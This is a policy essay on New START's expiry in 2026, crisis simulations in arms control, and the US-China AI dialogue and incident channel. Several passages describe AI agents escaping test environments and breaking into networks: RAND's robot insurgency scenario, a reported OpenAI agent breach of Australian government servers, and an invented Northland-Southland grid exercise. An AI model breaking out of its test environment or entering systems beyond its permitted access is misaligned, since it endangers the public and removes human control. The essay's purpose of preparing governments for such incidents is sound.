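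New START worked and was observed in its first nine years, but it did not require much of Russia, which already met two of the three limits when the treaty began. The warhead limit mattered later, when Russia exceeded it while deploying new missiles and had to get back under it by 2018. The United States made larger cuts, mostly by taking warheads off missiles and disabling launchers instead of destroying them. Russia objected to some of this, and *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, repeats Moscow's complaint that the Americans had wrongly stopped counting 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers.

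### The first Trump term

Trump's government said in 2018 that it would keep to New START until at least 2021. The following year its officials told the Senate that Russia had many shorter-range nuclear weapons and was developing new weapons the treaty did not cover, and that China was expanding its arsenal. In April 2019 Trump told his staff to prepare proposals for an agreement that included China, but China declined to take part. In the second half of 2020 American negotiators tried but failed to agree with Russia on a short extension of the treaty.

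Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty during his first term, but not from New START. The treaty's fixed duration may be one reason, since he could let it lapse without giving notice or citing any extraordinary events. Some analysts outside the government recommended letting it lapse, expecting that Russia would make concessions to get new limits on American forces. When Trump left office on 20 January 2021, the treaty had sixteen days left.

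### The extension of 2021

Biden's government announced on 21 January that it would seek the full five years. The two governments exchanged diplomatic notes on 26 January, the Russian parliament approved the extension the next day, and a final exchange of notes on 3 February completed the process. Biden did not need the Senate's approval because the treaty the Senate had approved in 2010 allowed for an extension. One of his officials argued that the treaty made even more sense when relations with Russia were hostile.

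New START survived because it could be extended and because of when it was due to expire. If it had entered into force three weeks earlier, in mid-January 2011, it would have expired while Trump was still president. The change of leader, usually a danger to a treaty, helped save this one. In February 2021 the treaty was still in force and both countries were observing it, but it was only partly working because there had been no on-site inspections for almost a year.

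### The end of inspections and commission meetings

The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. The commission last met in Geneva in October 2021, according to Bloomberg (2022). The data exchanges lasted longer, and the Arms Control Association reported that the figures from March 2022, the month after Russia invaded Ukraine, showed both sides still within the limits.

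That summer the United States said it was ready to resume inspections. On 8 August Russia barred inspectors from its facilities, complaining that American visa and travel restrictions would hamper its own inspectors. US officials could have solved that problem, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How the war in Ukraine hinders US-Russian nuclear arms control*. The long pause made this step easier for Russia, because declining to restart visits attracts less attention than halting them.

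The commission was due to discuss inspections at the end of November, in Cairo because Russia no longer considered Switzerland neutral. Russia called off the session the day before. *Russia Delays Meeting on New START* (Bugos, 2022) reports that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov blamed both the war and American implementation of the treaty, and called the move "not a cancellation, but a postponement". Russia did not return even though the treaty required two sessions a year, much as China had not kept to its maritime talks with the United States despite a yearly schedule.

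### Russia's suspension

In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine. Russia would resume participation only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and if France and Britain were brought into arms control talks. But he promised to keep within the treaty's limits. Suspension let Russia stop inspections while the limits still applied to both sides, whereas withdrawal would have freed the United States from them after three months.

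On 28 February Russia formally told Washington that it was suspending the treaty, and it stopped sending data and treaty notifications the same day. In March the United States replied that the suspension was legally invalid and proposed an emergency session of the commission, which Russia refused. The United States then stopped sharing its own updated data, and from June it withheld notifications too. It called these steps lawful countermeasures, meaning breaches that international law permits in response to another state's breach. By then the treaty had almost stopped working, though it was still in force.

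It also became harder to tell whether Russia was observing the treaty. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. But Russia had been close to the limit of 1,550 warheads when it last reported its numbers, and without data or inspections, the department thought it might have slightly exceeded that limit for part of the year. The report adds that even full inspections would have left some doubt, because inspectors checked only a sample of missiles.

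The Senate made this annual report a condition of approving the treaty. The Senate could not make Russia admit inspectors, but it could make the American government tell Congress what it knew and didn't know. NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't* points out that this duty, and others like it, applied only while the treaty was in force.

### The expiry and the single extension

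On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections. It also required Washington to avoid steps that would upset the nuclear balance, in particular a build-up of missile defences, according to Fakti (2026), a Bulgarian news site. Trump called the proposal a "good idea" but never formally answered it. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and hours later Trump called it "badly negotiated" and said he wanted a new and better one. *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026) reports that his spokeswoman said "Not to my knowledge" when asked whether the two countries had agreed to keep the old terms in the meantime.

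New START allowed only one extension, which the parties made in 2021 by exchanging notes. They could have amended the treaty to allow more time, but an amendment needed the same approval as the original treaty. An American president who wanted to keep the treaty in 2026 would therefore have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, whereas Biden had needed no vote to extend it in 2021. Neither START I nor the Moscow Treaty of 2002 (text published by Outlook India) limited the number of extensions.

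New START could be extended only once, so a one-year extension would have used up the option. This also weakened the case for an extension of less than five years, which some experts had suggested in 2019 and 2020 to keep pressure on Russia to negotiate. Biden and Putin extended the treaty for the full five years, which left the next decision to whoever won the 2024 American election.

The Senate had reason to want a final date, because without one a president could have kept renewing the limits it approved in 2010 without ever seeking its approval again. But the date also meant that the limits would lapse unless the United States and Russia finished a successor treaty by then, whatever their relations were like at the time.

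### Talks after the expiry

American and Russian officials were in Abu Dhabi for talks on Ukraine when New START expired. The Kremlin said they had agreed that arms control talks needed to start quickly. Axios reported that they had discussed observing the treaty's limits informally for six months. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, replied that an informal extension was hard to imagine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*. The two countries did agree to restore a high-level military dialogue that had stopped in 2021.

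On 11 February Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did not exceed them. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, also quotes him as expecting that the Americans were in no hurry to exceed them. Lavrov's statement resembles the separate promises that preserved SALT I's limits after 1977, but this time only Russia made one. Without data exchange or inspections, Russia's compliance is also hard to verify.

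The United States wanted any new agreement to include China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said China had more than 600 warheads, up from the low 200s in 2020, and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China refused to negotiate "at this stage" because its arsenal was much smaller than the American and Russian ones, and it urged Washington to accept Putin's offer. American officials met the Russians in Geneva on 23 February and planned to meet the Chinese the next day. But six months after New START expired, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian daily Kommersant, reported that Washington had declined to hold a dialogue under present conditions.

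Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met together for the first time on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first used in 1985, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they did not agree on any limits or on steps towards them. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) likewise describes the nuclear result as an agreement to continue discussions.

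More encouragingly, Xi's statement before the meeting omitted China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any arms control. The omission may have been a drafting accident, and by December there were still no negotiations. The five recognised nuclear powers have held a regular dialogue since 2010, but it has produced no arms reductions.

### Why did New START end?

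If New START's design was at fault, the flaw was that it allowed only one extension. That explains why the treaty ended in February 2026, but not why its limits ended too. Putin's offer to keep the limits was a political commitment that Trump could have accepted without the Senate. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, as saying that an extension would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legal. A treaty with unlimited extensions would probably have expired on the same day. To leave a permanent treaty, Trump would have had to give notice and state his reasons, which he had twice been willing to do with other treaties.

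The war in Ukraine explains more about the treaty's last years. Inspections had stopped two years before the invasion, but the war gave Russia its reason for refusing to restart them and then for suspending the treaty. Biden and Putin had begun talks on what should follow New START, but the Americans ended them after three meetings when Russia invaded, so most of the five-year extension passed without negotiations on a successor. The war did not make Russia give up the treaty's limits, however, and Putin offered to keep them while it was still going on.

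China's build-up is the reason American officials give most often. They argue that the United States now has to deter two large nuclear powers at once, so it can't accept limits set with only one of them in mind. This argument has some force against another five or ten years of New START, but less against a one-year freeze, since Rubio did not expect China to reach 1,000 warheads until 2030. Trump also told an interviewer in January 2026 that he would make a deal with Russia without China, and he first demanded China's inclusion in 2019, before most of the growth that Rubio cited.

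Others blame American policy. In Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball writes that Trump let the treaty expire without trying to negotiate a successor and turned down the chance to gain time for one. In Sputnik's *New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026), Russia's ambassador in Geneva makes the harsher claim that Washington wanted to be free to expand its deployed arsenal. DiNanno did say that the United States could put stored nuclear weapons to use if the president ordered it, but this does not show that expansion was the motive.

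Comparing 2021 with 2026 supports Kimball's view. Russia was willing to keep the limits both times, while the American government was willing only in 2021. But Russia was also offering less in 2026. The treaty Biden extended still provided data and a right to inspect. Under Putin's offer, Trump would have had only Russia's word and American satellites to rely on for the warhead limit, and the State Department could no longer confirm that Russia was keeping to it.

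## What can crisis simulations do for an agreement?

When New START expired, American and Russian inspectors had not visited each other's nuclear bases for almost six years. If the two governments ever agree on new inspections, many of the inspectors will be doing the job for the first time. A crisis simulation, an exercise in which officials or experts act out their responses to an invented emergency, can give them practice before a real dispute. In some simulations, participants rehearse a treaty's procedures with real equipment and deadlines. In others, one government tests its own decisions in private. A few bring officials or experts from rival countries together in the same exercise.

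### Rehearsing a treaty's procedures

After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, governments adopted two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents to other countries and one on helping each other respond. The IAEA tests both every three to five years in an exercise called ConvEx-3. According to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025), the latest exercise began on 24 June 2025 and lasted 36 hours. More than 75 countries and 10 international organisations responded to an imaginary release of radioactive material from Romania's Cernavodă power plant. They had to share information and choose protective measures in real time, while the organisers added cyber threats and simulated social media posts.

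Rivals attend this exercise together. In 2025, teams from seven countries, including the United States, practised measuring radiation, and a Chinese medical centre responded on treatment and public health, as described in China CDC's *“ConvEx-3 (2025)” International Nuclear Emergency Communication Exercise Successfully Concluded*. Romania hosted the first ConvEx-3 in 2005, and the IAEA lists Mexico, Morocco, Hungary and the United Arab Emirates as the next four hosts. The series may have lasted partly because the scenario is an accident, so no government has to accuse another. After the 2025 exercise, the IAEA collected feedback for a conference in Riyadh that December, and the NEA, the OECD's nuclear energy agency, joined other organisations in looking for gaps.

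In a 2014 exercise in Jordan, by contrast, one team played the suspect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty will let members request an on-site inspection if they suspect a secret nuclear explosion, but it is not yet in force, so its inspectors have never carried out a real inspection. *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015) describes the scenario, in which the invented state of Alluvia accused its neighbour Maridia of a test after sensors detected a magnitude 4 tremor and radioactive xenon. Forty inspectors had 30 days, instead of the treaty's maximum of 130, to search 1,000 square kilometres beside the Dead Sea.

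The inspectors marked 29 suspicious areas and gradually narrowed their search to two. Maridia's team blamed an earthquake and a factory making medical isotopes, delayed the inspectors' drilling machines for a few days and declared part of a quarry off limits. When the cap of a pipe came off in an inspector's hand, the Maridians threatened to bar the inspectors from the site. The inspectors still found xenon and argon in the soil that pointed to a nuclear explosion.

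Experts from seven countries, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, had written the scenario together. They set off three chemical explosions to produce tremors and added radioactive gas to some of the samples. Because the inspectors were looking for evidence that the organisers had planted, the head of the test-ban organisation overstated the result in saying that the exercise had shown it was "absolutely hopeless" to try to hide a nuclear explosion (CTBTO, *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*, 2014). Mackby reports that some of the inspectors missed obvious signs, that they took too few samples, and that several instruments failed, probably because nobody had run them often enough in storage.

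The exercise also skipped the vote to approve an inspection, which is the step rivals would be most likely to fight over. Thirty of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must vote in favor within 96 hours of a request, and the exercise started as if they had.

A comparison with the first such exercise, in Kazakhstan in 2008, suggests that the inspectors learned from practice. They used 10 of the treaty's 17 inspection techniques in Kazakhstan and 15 in Jordan, and the head of the evaluation team told Inter Press Service that they had clearly improved. The United States stayed away in 2008, under George W. Bush, but sent experts in 2014, under Barack Obama. The exercises thus continued while one US administration was hostile, and its successor could return without a Senate vote. But taking part in Jordan has not persuaded China, Egypt, Iran, Israel or the United States to ratify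 the treaty. The Jordan exercise cost about $20 million in money and services.

Rehearsals had a more direct effect on the Chemical Weapons Convention, because governments held them before they had agreed on the text. In the late 1980s many governments carried out trial inspections at their own chemical plants and shared the results with the other negotiators. Britain also practised challenge inspections at its military sites. Those exercises suggested that staff could cover secret equipment or lock away papers and still show inspectors that a site held no chemical weapons. The convention adopted this approach, known as managed access, and Maridia relied on the test ban's version when it closed part of the quarry. No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so the convention's inspectors can only practise them in exercises.

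### Games that one government plays

In September 1961, weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling ran two games at Camp David about crises over Western access to Berlin. The players were officials from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. One team played the West, another played the Soviet Union, and a control group decided what followed from each move. Both teams kept finding ways to avoid a fight, even when the control group tried to provoke one. They also found it hard to send a message through a military move, because the other team often misread it.

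It is hard to say what the Berlin games changed. In October John F. Kennedy approved a plan to respond to pressure on Berlin in steps, starting well short of nuclear weapons, but his advisers had been working on such plans before the games. Schelling and others also urged a direct line between Washington and Moscow, but the two governments did not agree to set one up until June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, in which they had waited hours for each other's messages.

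Proud Prophet, a Pentagon game in June 1983, ended very differently. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took part in secret, and the players used actual US war plans. Political scientist Paul Bracken recounts in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) that the American side fired a few nuclear weapons to persuade the Soviet Union to stop fighting. The Soviet team took this as an attack and responded with a much larger one, and the first exchanges killed a simulated half a billion people.

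Bracken credits Proud Prophet with ending talk of limited nuclear war among senior officials. His claim is hard to check because the US government has released only a heavily censored record of the game, and Reagan had already said in 1982 that nobody could win a nuclear war. Neither Proud Prophet nor the Berlin games were about a treaty, but a government could use the same method to find out what it would do if a treaty partner turned away its inspectors, and whether leaving the treaty would improve or worsen its position.

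### Games that rivals play together

American and Chinese officials played war games about cyber attacks in Beijing in June 2011 and in Washington that December. A think tank from each country organised them so that officials could speak more freely than in formal talks. Mail & Guardian's *US and China engage in cyber war games* (2012) reports that State Department and Pentagon officials started as observers and then joined in, and that the Chinese side did much the same. In the first game, each side had to say how it would respond to a sophisticated computer virus like Stuxnet, which had damaged Iran's nuclear programme. In the second, each side knew the attack had come from the other's country. James Lewis, the American organiser, said the first game went well and the second "not so well".

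The two governments opened an official working group on cyber security in 2013, though there is no evidence that the games led to it. China suspended the group in May 2014, after the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking.

Dialogue between unofficial experts has been steadier. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. According to Brookings (2025), largely the same people had met for 11 rounds by January 2025, through a change of American president.

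Experts in unofficial US-China talks have also used a roleplay about an accident, which a former American official described in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). One invented country's weapon kills another country's pilot, and the government responsible for the weapon has to show that an algorithm was at fault. The players realised that neither side would believe this explanation unless they had already worked on safety standards in detail. The official said this persuaded the Chinese participants to go beyond general principles. The group then drafted guidelines for testing military AI, including standards for investigating an accident. The official, who spoke anonymously, took part in the talks and wanted them to look useful, and the guidelines do not bind either government.

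### How could a simulation help an agreement last?

A simulation can train officials who were not there when their governments negotiated the agreement, but the benefit shrinks as those officials change jobs. If a quarter of the officials who deal with a treaty leave their posts each year, only 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent, of those who took part in an exercise will still be there after four years, which is about the usual gap between ConvEx-3 exercises. A short exercise every year would probably help new officials more than a large one every four or five years, although it could not test laboratories and drilling machines.

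Rehearsals also uncover practical faults that diplomats might never notice, such as the neglected instruments in Jordan. These faults can become political. If an inspector's detector fails during a real dispute, the accused government can say the inspectors found nothing, and the accuser can call the inspectors incompetent.

Joint games can show each side how the other reasons. In the talks DefenseScoop describes, the American and Chinese experts had been using different definitions of an autonomous weapon, and they discovered this only when both sides wrote theirs down. But players may hide what their governments would do, or recite official positions. The former official assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect intelligence on the Americans.

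### Exercises that look like preparations for war

In November 1983 NATO officers in Western Europe held Able Archer 83, a five-day exercise in the procedures for ordering a nuclear attack. NATO ran such exercises every year, but this one included some new procedures and took place when relations with the Soviet Union were very bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner two months earlier, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe. Soviet commanders put some of their aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the head of US Air Force intelligence in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response.

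Researchers and officials have disagreed about how close this came to war. In 1990 a board that advised the president on intelligence concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" without meaning to. American intelligence agencies had judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not really expect an attack. The historian Simon Miles, who used Warsaw Pact archives, went further in 2020 and called the war scare a myth. Much of the disagreement is about what a few Soviet leaders privately believed, and many of the records that could settle it are still closed. The alert is worrying even if the sceptics are right, because a similar American alert could have led to another Soviet one.

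Governments later agreed to warn each other about large exercises. Under the Stockholm Document of 1986, a political commitment among 35 states, they had to give 42 days' notice of exercises in Europe with at least 13,000 troops. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give 14 days' notice of one major heavy-bomber exercise each year. Neither rule would have covered Able Archer, which consisted mostly of messages between headquarters.

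An AI exercise would probably also fall outside such rules. If officials ran it on working power or military networks, the other country might detect the activity and mistake it for the start of a cyber attack. They could avoid most of this risk by announcing the date, marking every message as an exercise and using copies of the networks.

### How far can the results be trusted?

The Berlin games ended in restraint and Proud Prophet in catastrophe, but the two had different players, scenarios and rules, so one cannot tell which difference mattered. Andrew Reddie and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2018 that traditional war games generally have this problem. They have few players and no comparison group, and outsiders often cannot examine the results. Reddie's group proposed running games as experiments, in which researchers change one condition, assign players at random and record every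 move. Their own online game, SIGNAL, could attract many players and let researchers vary which weapons a country had, but a volunteer at a computer may not decide as a defence minister would.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider were more favourable in 2022, arguing that games can supply evidence on events too rare to study in other ways, such as nuclear crises. Players argue in groups and face the consequences of their earlier moves, which is hard to reproduce in a survey. The researchers also warned that the choice of players and scenario affects how widely the results apply. A pattern across many games is better evidence than one memorable result. Pauly had earlier found such a pattern in the records of American games from 1958 to 1972, in which senior players were usually reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

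A small number of sessions can easily mislead. Suppose a share q of all comparable groups would not behave in a certain way. The chance that n groups picked at random would all behave that way is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If only half of all groups would make a particular choice in a crisis simulation, four groups in a row would still make it about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). Four sessions with the same result are therefore too few to show that nearly every group would act alike. The evidence is weaker still because organisers rarely pick their players at random.

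### AI crisis exercises in 2025 and 2026

RAND, an American research organisation, has published the most detail on its AI exercises. Rich Girven, who works on them, counted 52 sessions in one year, covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play. Each session lasts two hours, which implies about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of a crisis simulation, the first in spring 2025. Players act as the president's senior security advisers after a cyber attack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and utilities across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. They first respond without knowing who is behind the attack, then learn in the second round that AI agents have been acting on their own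 and are spreading around the world. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former American officials, and 11 of those officials played in the same session.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If AI agents had acted alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly do both at once. Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres the attack might have reached.

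This suggests that an early message from Beijing could help a lot in such a crisis, if Washington believed it. The roleplay about the dead pilot gives some reason to doubt that Washington would, unless the two sides had agreed beforehand on what evidence to show.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven sessions held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China stirs up American anger about AI and lost jobs, and physical attacks on AI infrastructure follow. The players again struggled to identify those responsible in time to respond. Because the scenario made China the attacker from the start, it could not show when the two governments might cooperate. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a biological scenario that led to proposals for better disease surveillance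 and early warning.

Three exercises in Europe had more senior players. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model from a state-funded developer, for a wave of cyber attacks. Then a rival releases an equally capable model that anyone can download, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and they found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis. They also disagreed over whether to share information about the threat with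 possible adversaries.

Other organisers have run smaller exercises. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* is based on a full-day exercise that Canada's Privy Council Office and a Canadian think tank held in spring 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a workshop in Washington where players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control over AI. In July 2026, members of two congressional committees and their staff took part in a war game about AI-backed cyber attacks during a Taiwan crisis, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). Legislators are useful to train because they stay through changes of president more often than White House staff do.

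No published AI crisis exercise from 2025 or 2026 appears to have included Chinese players. When an American plays a Chinese minister, the other Americans learn only what their colleague thinks a Chinese minister would do. Unofficial contacts have continued, though, and Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* mentions quiet talks on loss of control and AI-enabled cyber threats. The experts in those talks may have played scenarios in private.

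### Do simulations make treaties last longer?

No study appears to have tested whether simulations lengthen the life of a treaty. The accident conventions had been in force for almost two decades before the first ConvEx-3 exercise, and the test-ban treaty has never entered into force despite its exercises.

A researcher could add joint exercises to the survival models used for alliances, but the selection problem would make the results hard to interpret. It would be easier to measure whether practice makes officials faster and more accurate in a later exercise. That would be evidence about whether a treaty is working, but not about whether a new president would keep it.

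### A worked exercise on an AI accident

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Alpert wrote in *US v China* that the incident raised the prospect of AI committing hostile acts without any political decision. American and Chinese experts have warned that a government might have only minutes to judge whether such an act was deliberate, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

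Two rivals could rehearse this in an afternoon. In the invented example below, a company in Northland trains AI agents to find weaknesses in a copy of a power grid's software. A configuration error lets the agents reach the internet, and they enter Southland's real grid.

Each country has a team of eight in its own room: a national security adviser, officials from the foreign and defence ministries, the head of the cyber agency, a lawyer, a press officer, a duty officer who alone can send messages to the other side, and an executive. Northland's executive comes from the AI company and Southland's from the grid operator. At least half of each team should be new to their jobs. Two people from each country form the control group, which writes the scenario and keeps secret what really happened in it, as the organisers did in Jordan. The teams communicate through a copy of whatever line their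 governments have, such as the incident channel that Washington and Beijing are planning.

| Minute | Northland learns | Southland learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The grid operator finds unknown software in its control system |
| 15 | Some agents have left the test network | A substation shuts down and 200,000 people lose power |
| 30 | The company does not know where the agents went | The traffic came from a Northland data centre |
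| 50 | The company has stopped most agents but may have missed some | A second operator finds the software, and the military asks to raise its alert |
| 75 | The press blames Northland for the blackout | Legislators demand retaliation |
| 100 | Logs show that nobody ordered the attack, but they contain company secrets | The agents try to enter a military network |
| 130 | The company stops the last agents | Power returns |
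| 150 | Both teams meet to compare what they knew | Both teams meet to compare what they knew |

An observer in each room records the following:

- Minutes to first message, counted from when a team could first have known that something was wrong. If Northland writes at minute 47, it has taken 32 minutes.
- Minutes from that message to a reply from someone with authority to make decisions.
- How many of five facts the first message contains: what happened, when it began, which systems are at risk, what the sender is doing to stop it, and whom to call.
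- Steps that would be hard to reverse, such as a counterattack or a public accusation, that either team takes before the two have spoken.
- Whether the message convinces anyone. Southland's players privately write down the probability that the attack was deliberate, before and after they hear from Northland. A fall from 70 to 40 percent would be a drop of 30 points.

In some sessions the control group should secretly make the attack deliberate and tell Northland's team to call it an accident. Otherwise Southland's players would learn to believe every apology. An agreed procedure for sharing evidence works if it lowers their suspicion much more when the attack was an accident than when Northland is lying.

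The organisers could also test whether a prepared message form saves time, by giving it to half of the pairs of teams at random. Suppose the first message takes 60 minutes on average without the form and 40 with it, and that times in each group vary with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20/20)² ≈ 16 sessions,

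or 32 in all. RAND managed more than that in a year, though mostly not with senior officials. Unofficial experts from both countries could play most of the sessions, and serving officials could then play a few to see whether they behave in the same way. Within six months the two governments should change the procedures that failed. They could test the changes the next year with a new scenario and players who had not seen the first one.

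## How durable are the present international arrangements on AI?

Officials could not yet run such an exercise on a real line, because by 4 December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents but had published no procedures for using it. The channel is the latest of several promises on AI that the two governments have made since 2024, all of them political commitments. Other states cooperate through a Council of Europe convention, two United Nations bodies and a series of summits.

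### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes the poor result to a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. The two governments did not hold a second round while Joe Biden was president.

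In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to change its policy, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. A later president could drop the commitment without notice, but would have little reason to.

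The talks revived in 2026, after the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold a dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, chaired the session. *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Bessent then told an interviewer the two sides had agreed on a hotline for AI incidents and would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months.

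Trump and Xi endorsed both the dialogue and the channel during Xi's visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for "SI incidents". It also claimed that the two sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, the term Trump prefers. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) described the same dialogue and channel but used "AI" throughout and put the next round in November.

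The difference in dates is trivial, but the difference in names could matter. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a government that did not want to report an accident with an ordinary AI agent could argue that it was not an "SI incident". Officials also have no single signed text to consult if they disagree, and the only date set in either account is for the next session.

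On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI but did not specify what kind. The next day Trump told reporters in Washington that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ noted that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

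Bessent described a more specific result, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This version might not cover a drone choosing a target, which the first would. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives the more general Chinese wording, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

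VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks contained the military understanding. A future American official who wanted to know what Trump had promised would have to start from a television interview. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. It is therefore weaker than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both governments put in writing, though it covered only one decision.

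It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. In mid-November, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that the two governments had confirmed it for the 27th and were preparing it through the trade consultations. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the session had taken place. The same report says that in September the governments had agreed only to meet in the fourth quarter, so officials could meet in December and still claim to be on time.

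### What the incident channel still lacks

Commentators differ on what counts as an AI incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, a break-in that uses AI or a market crash. Among experts interviewed by VOA, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested giving notice whenever an autonomous agent gets into websites or other internet resources in the United States or China without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, included both deliberate attacks and research accidents.

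These definitions would produce different results in a case like the one in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a notice, but Chan's might not have unless the breach had done serious damage. A government is also unlikely to report an attack it ordered itself.

**A threshold for notice.** Even with an agreed definition, the two sides must decide how serious an incident has to be to require a message. Suppose that companies in one country record 400 cases a year in which an agent gets out of its test environment, and that four of them could look like an attack to the other government. If every case requires a message, the channel will carry more than one a day, and 99 in 100 will be unimportant. Officials may stop reading them closely. If only deaths or heavy damage require a message,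 the other side may have begun to respond before one is sent. A low threshold still has an advantage, because routine messages keep the channel staffed and tested, as they do at the American and Russian nuclear centres.

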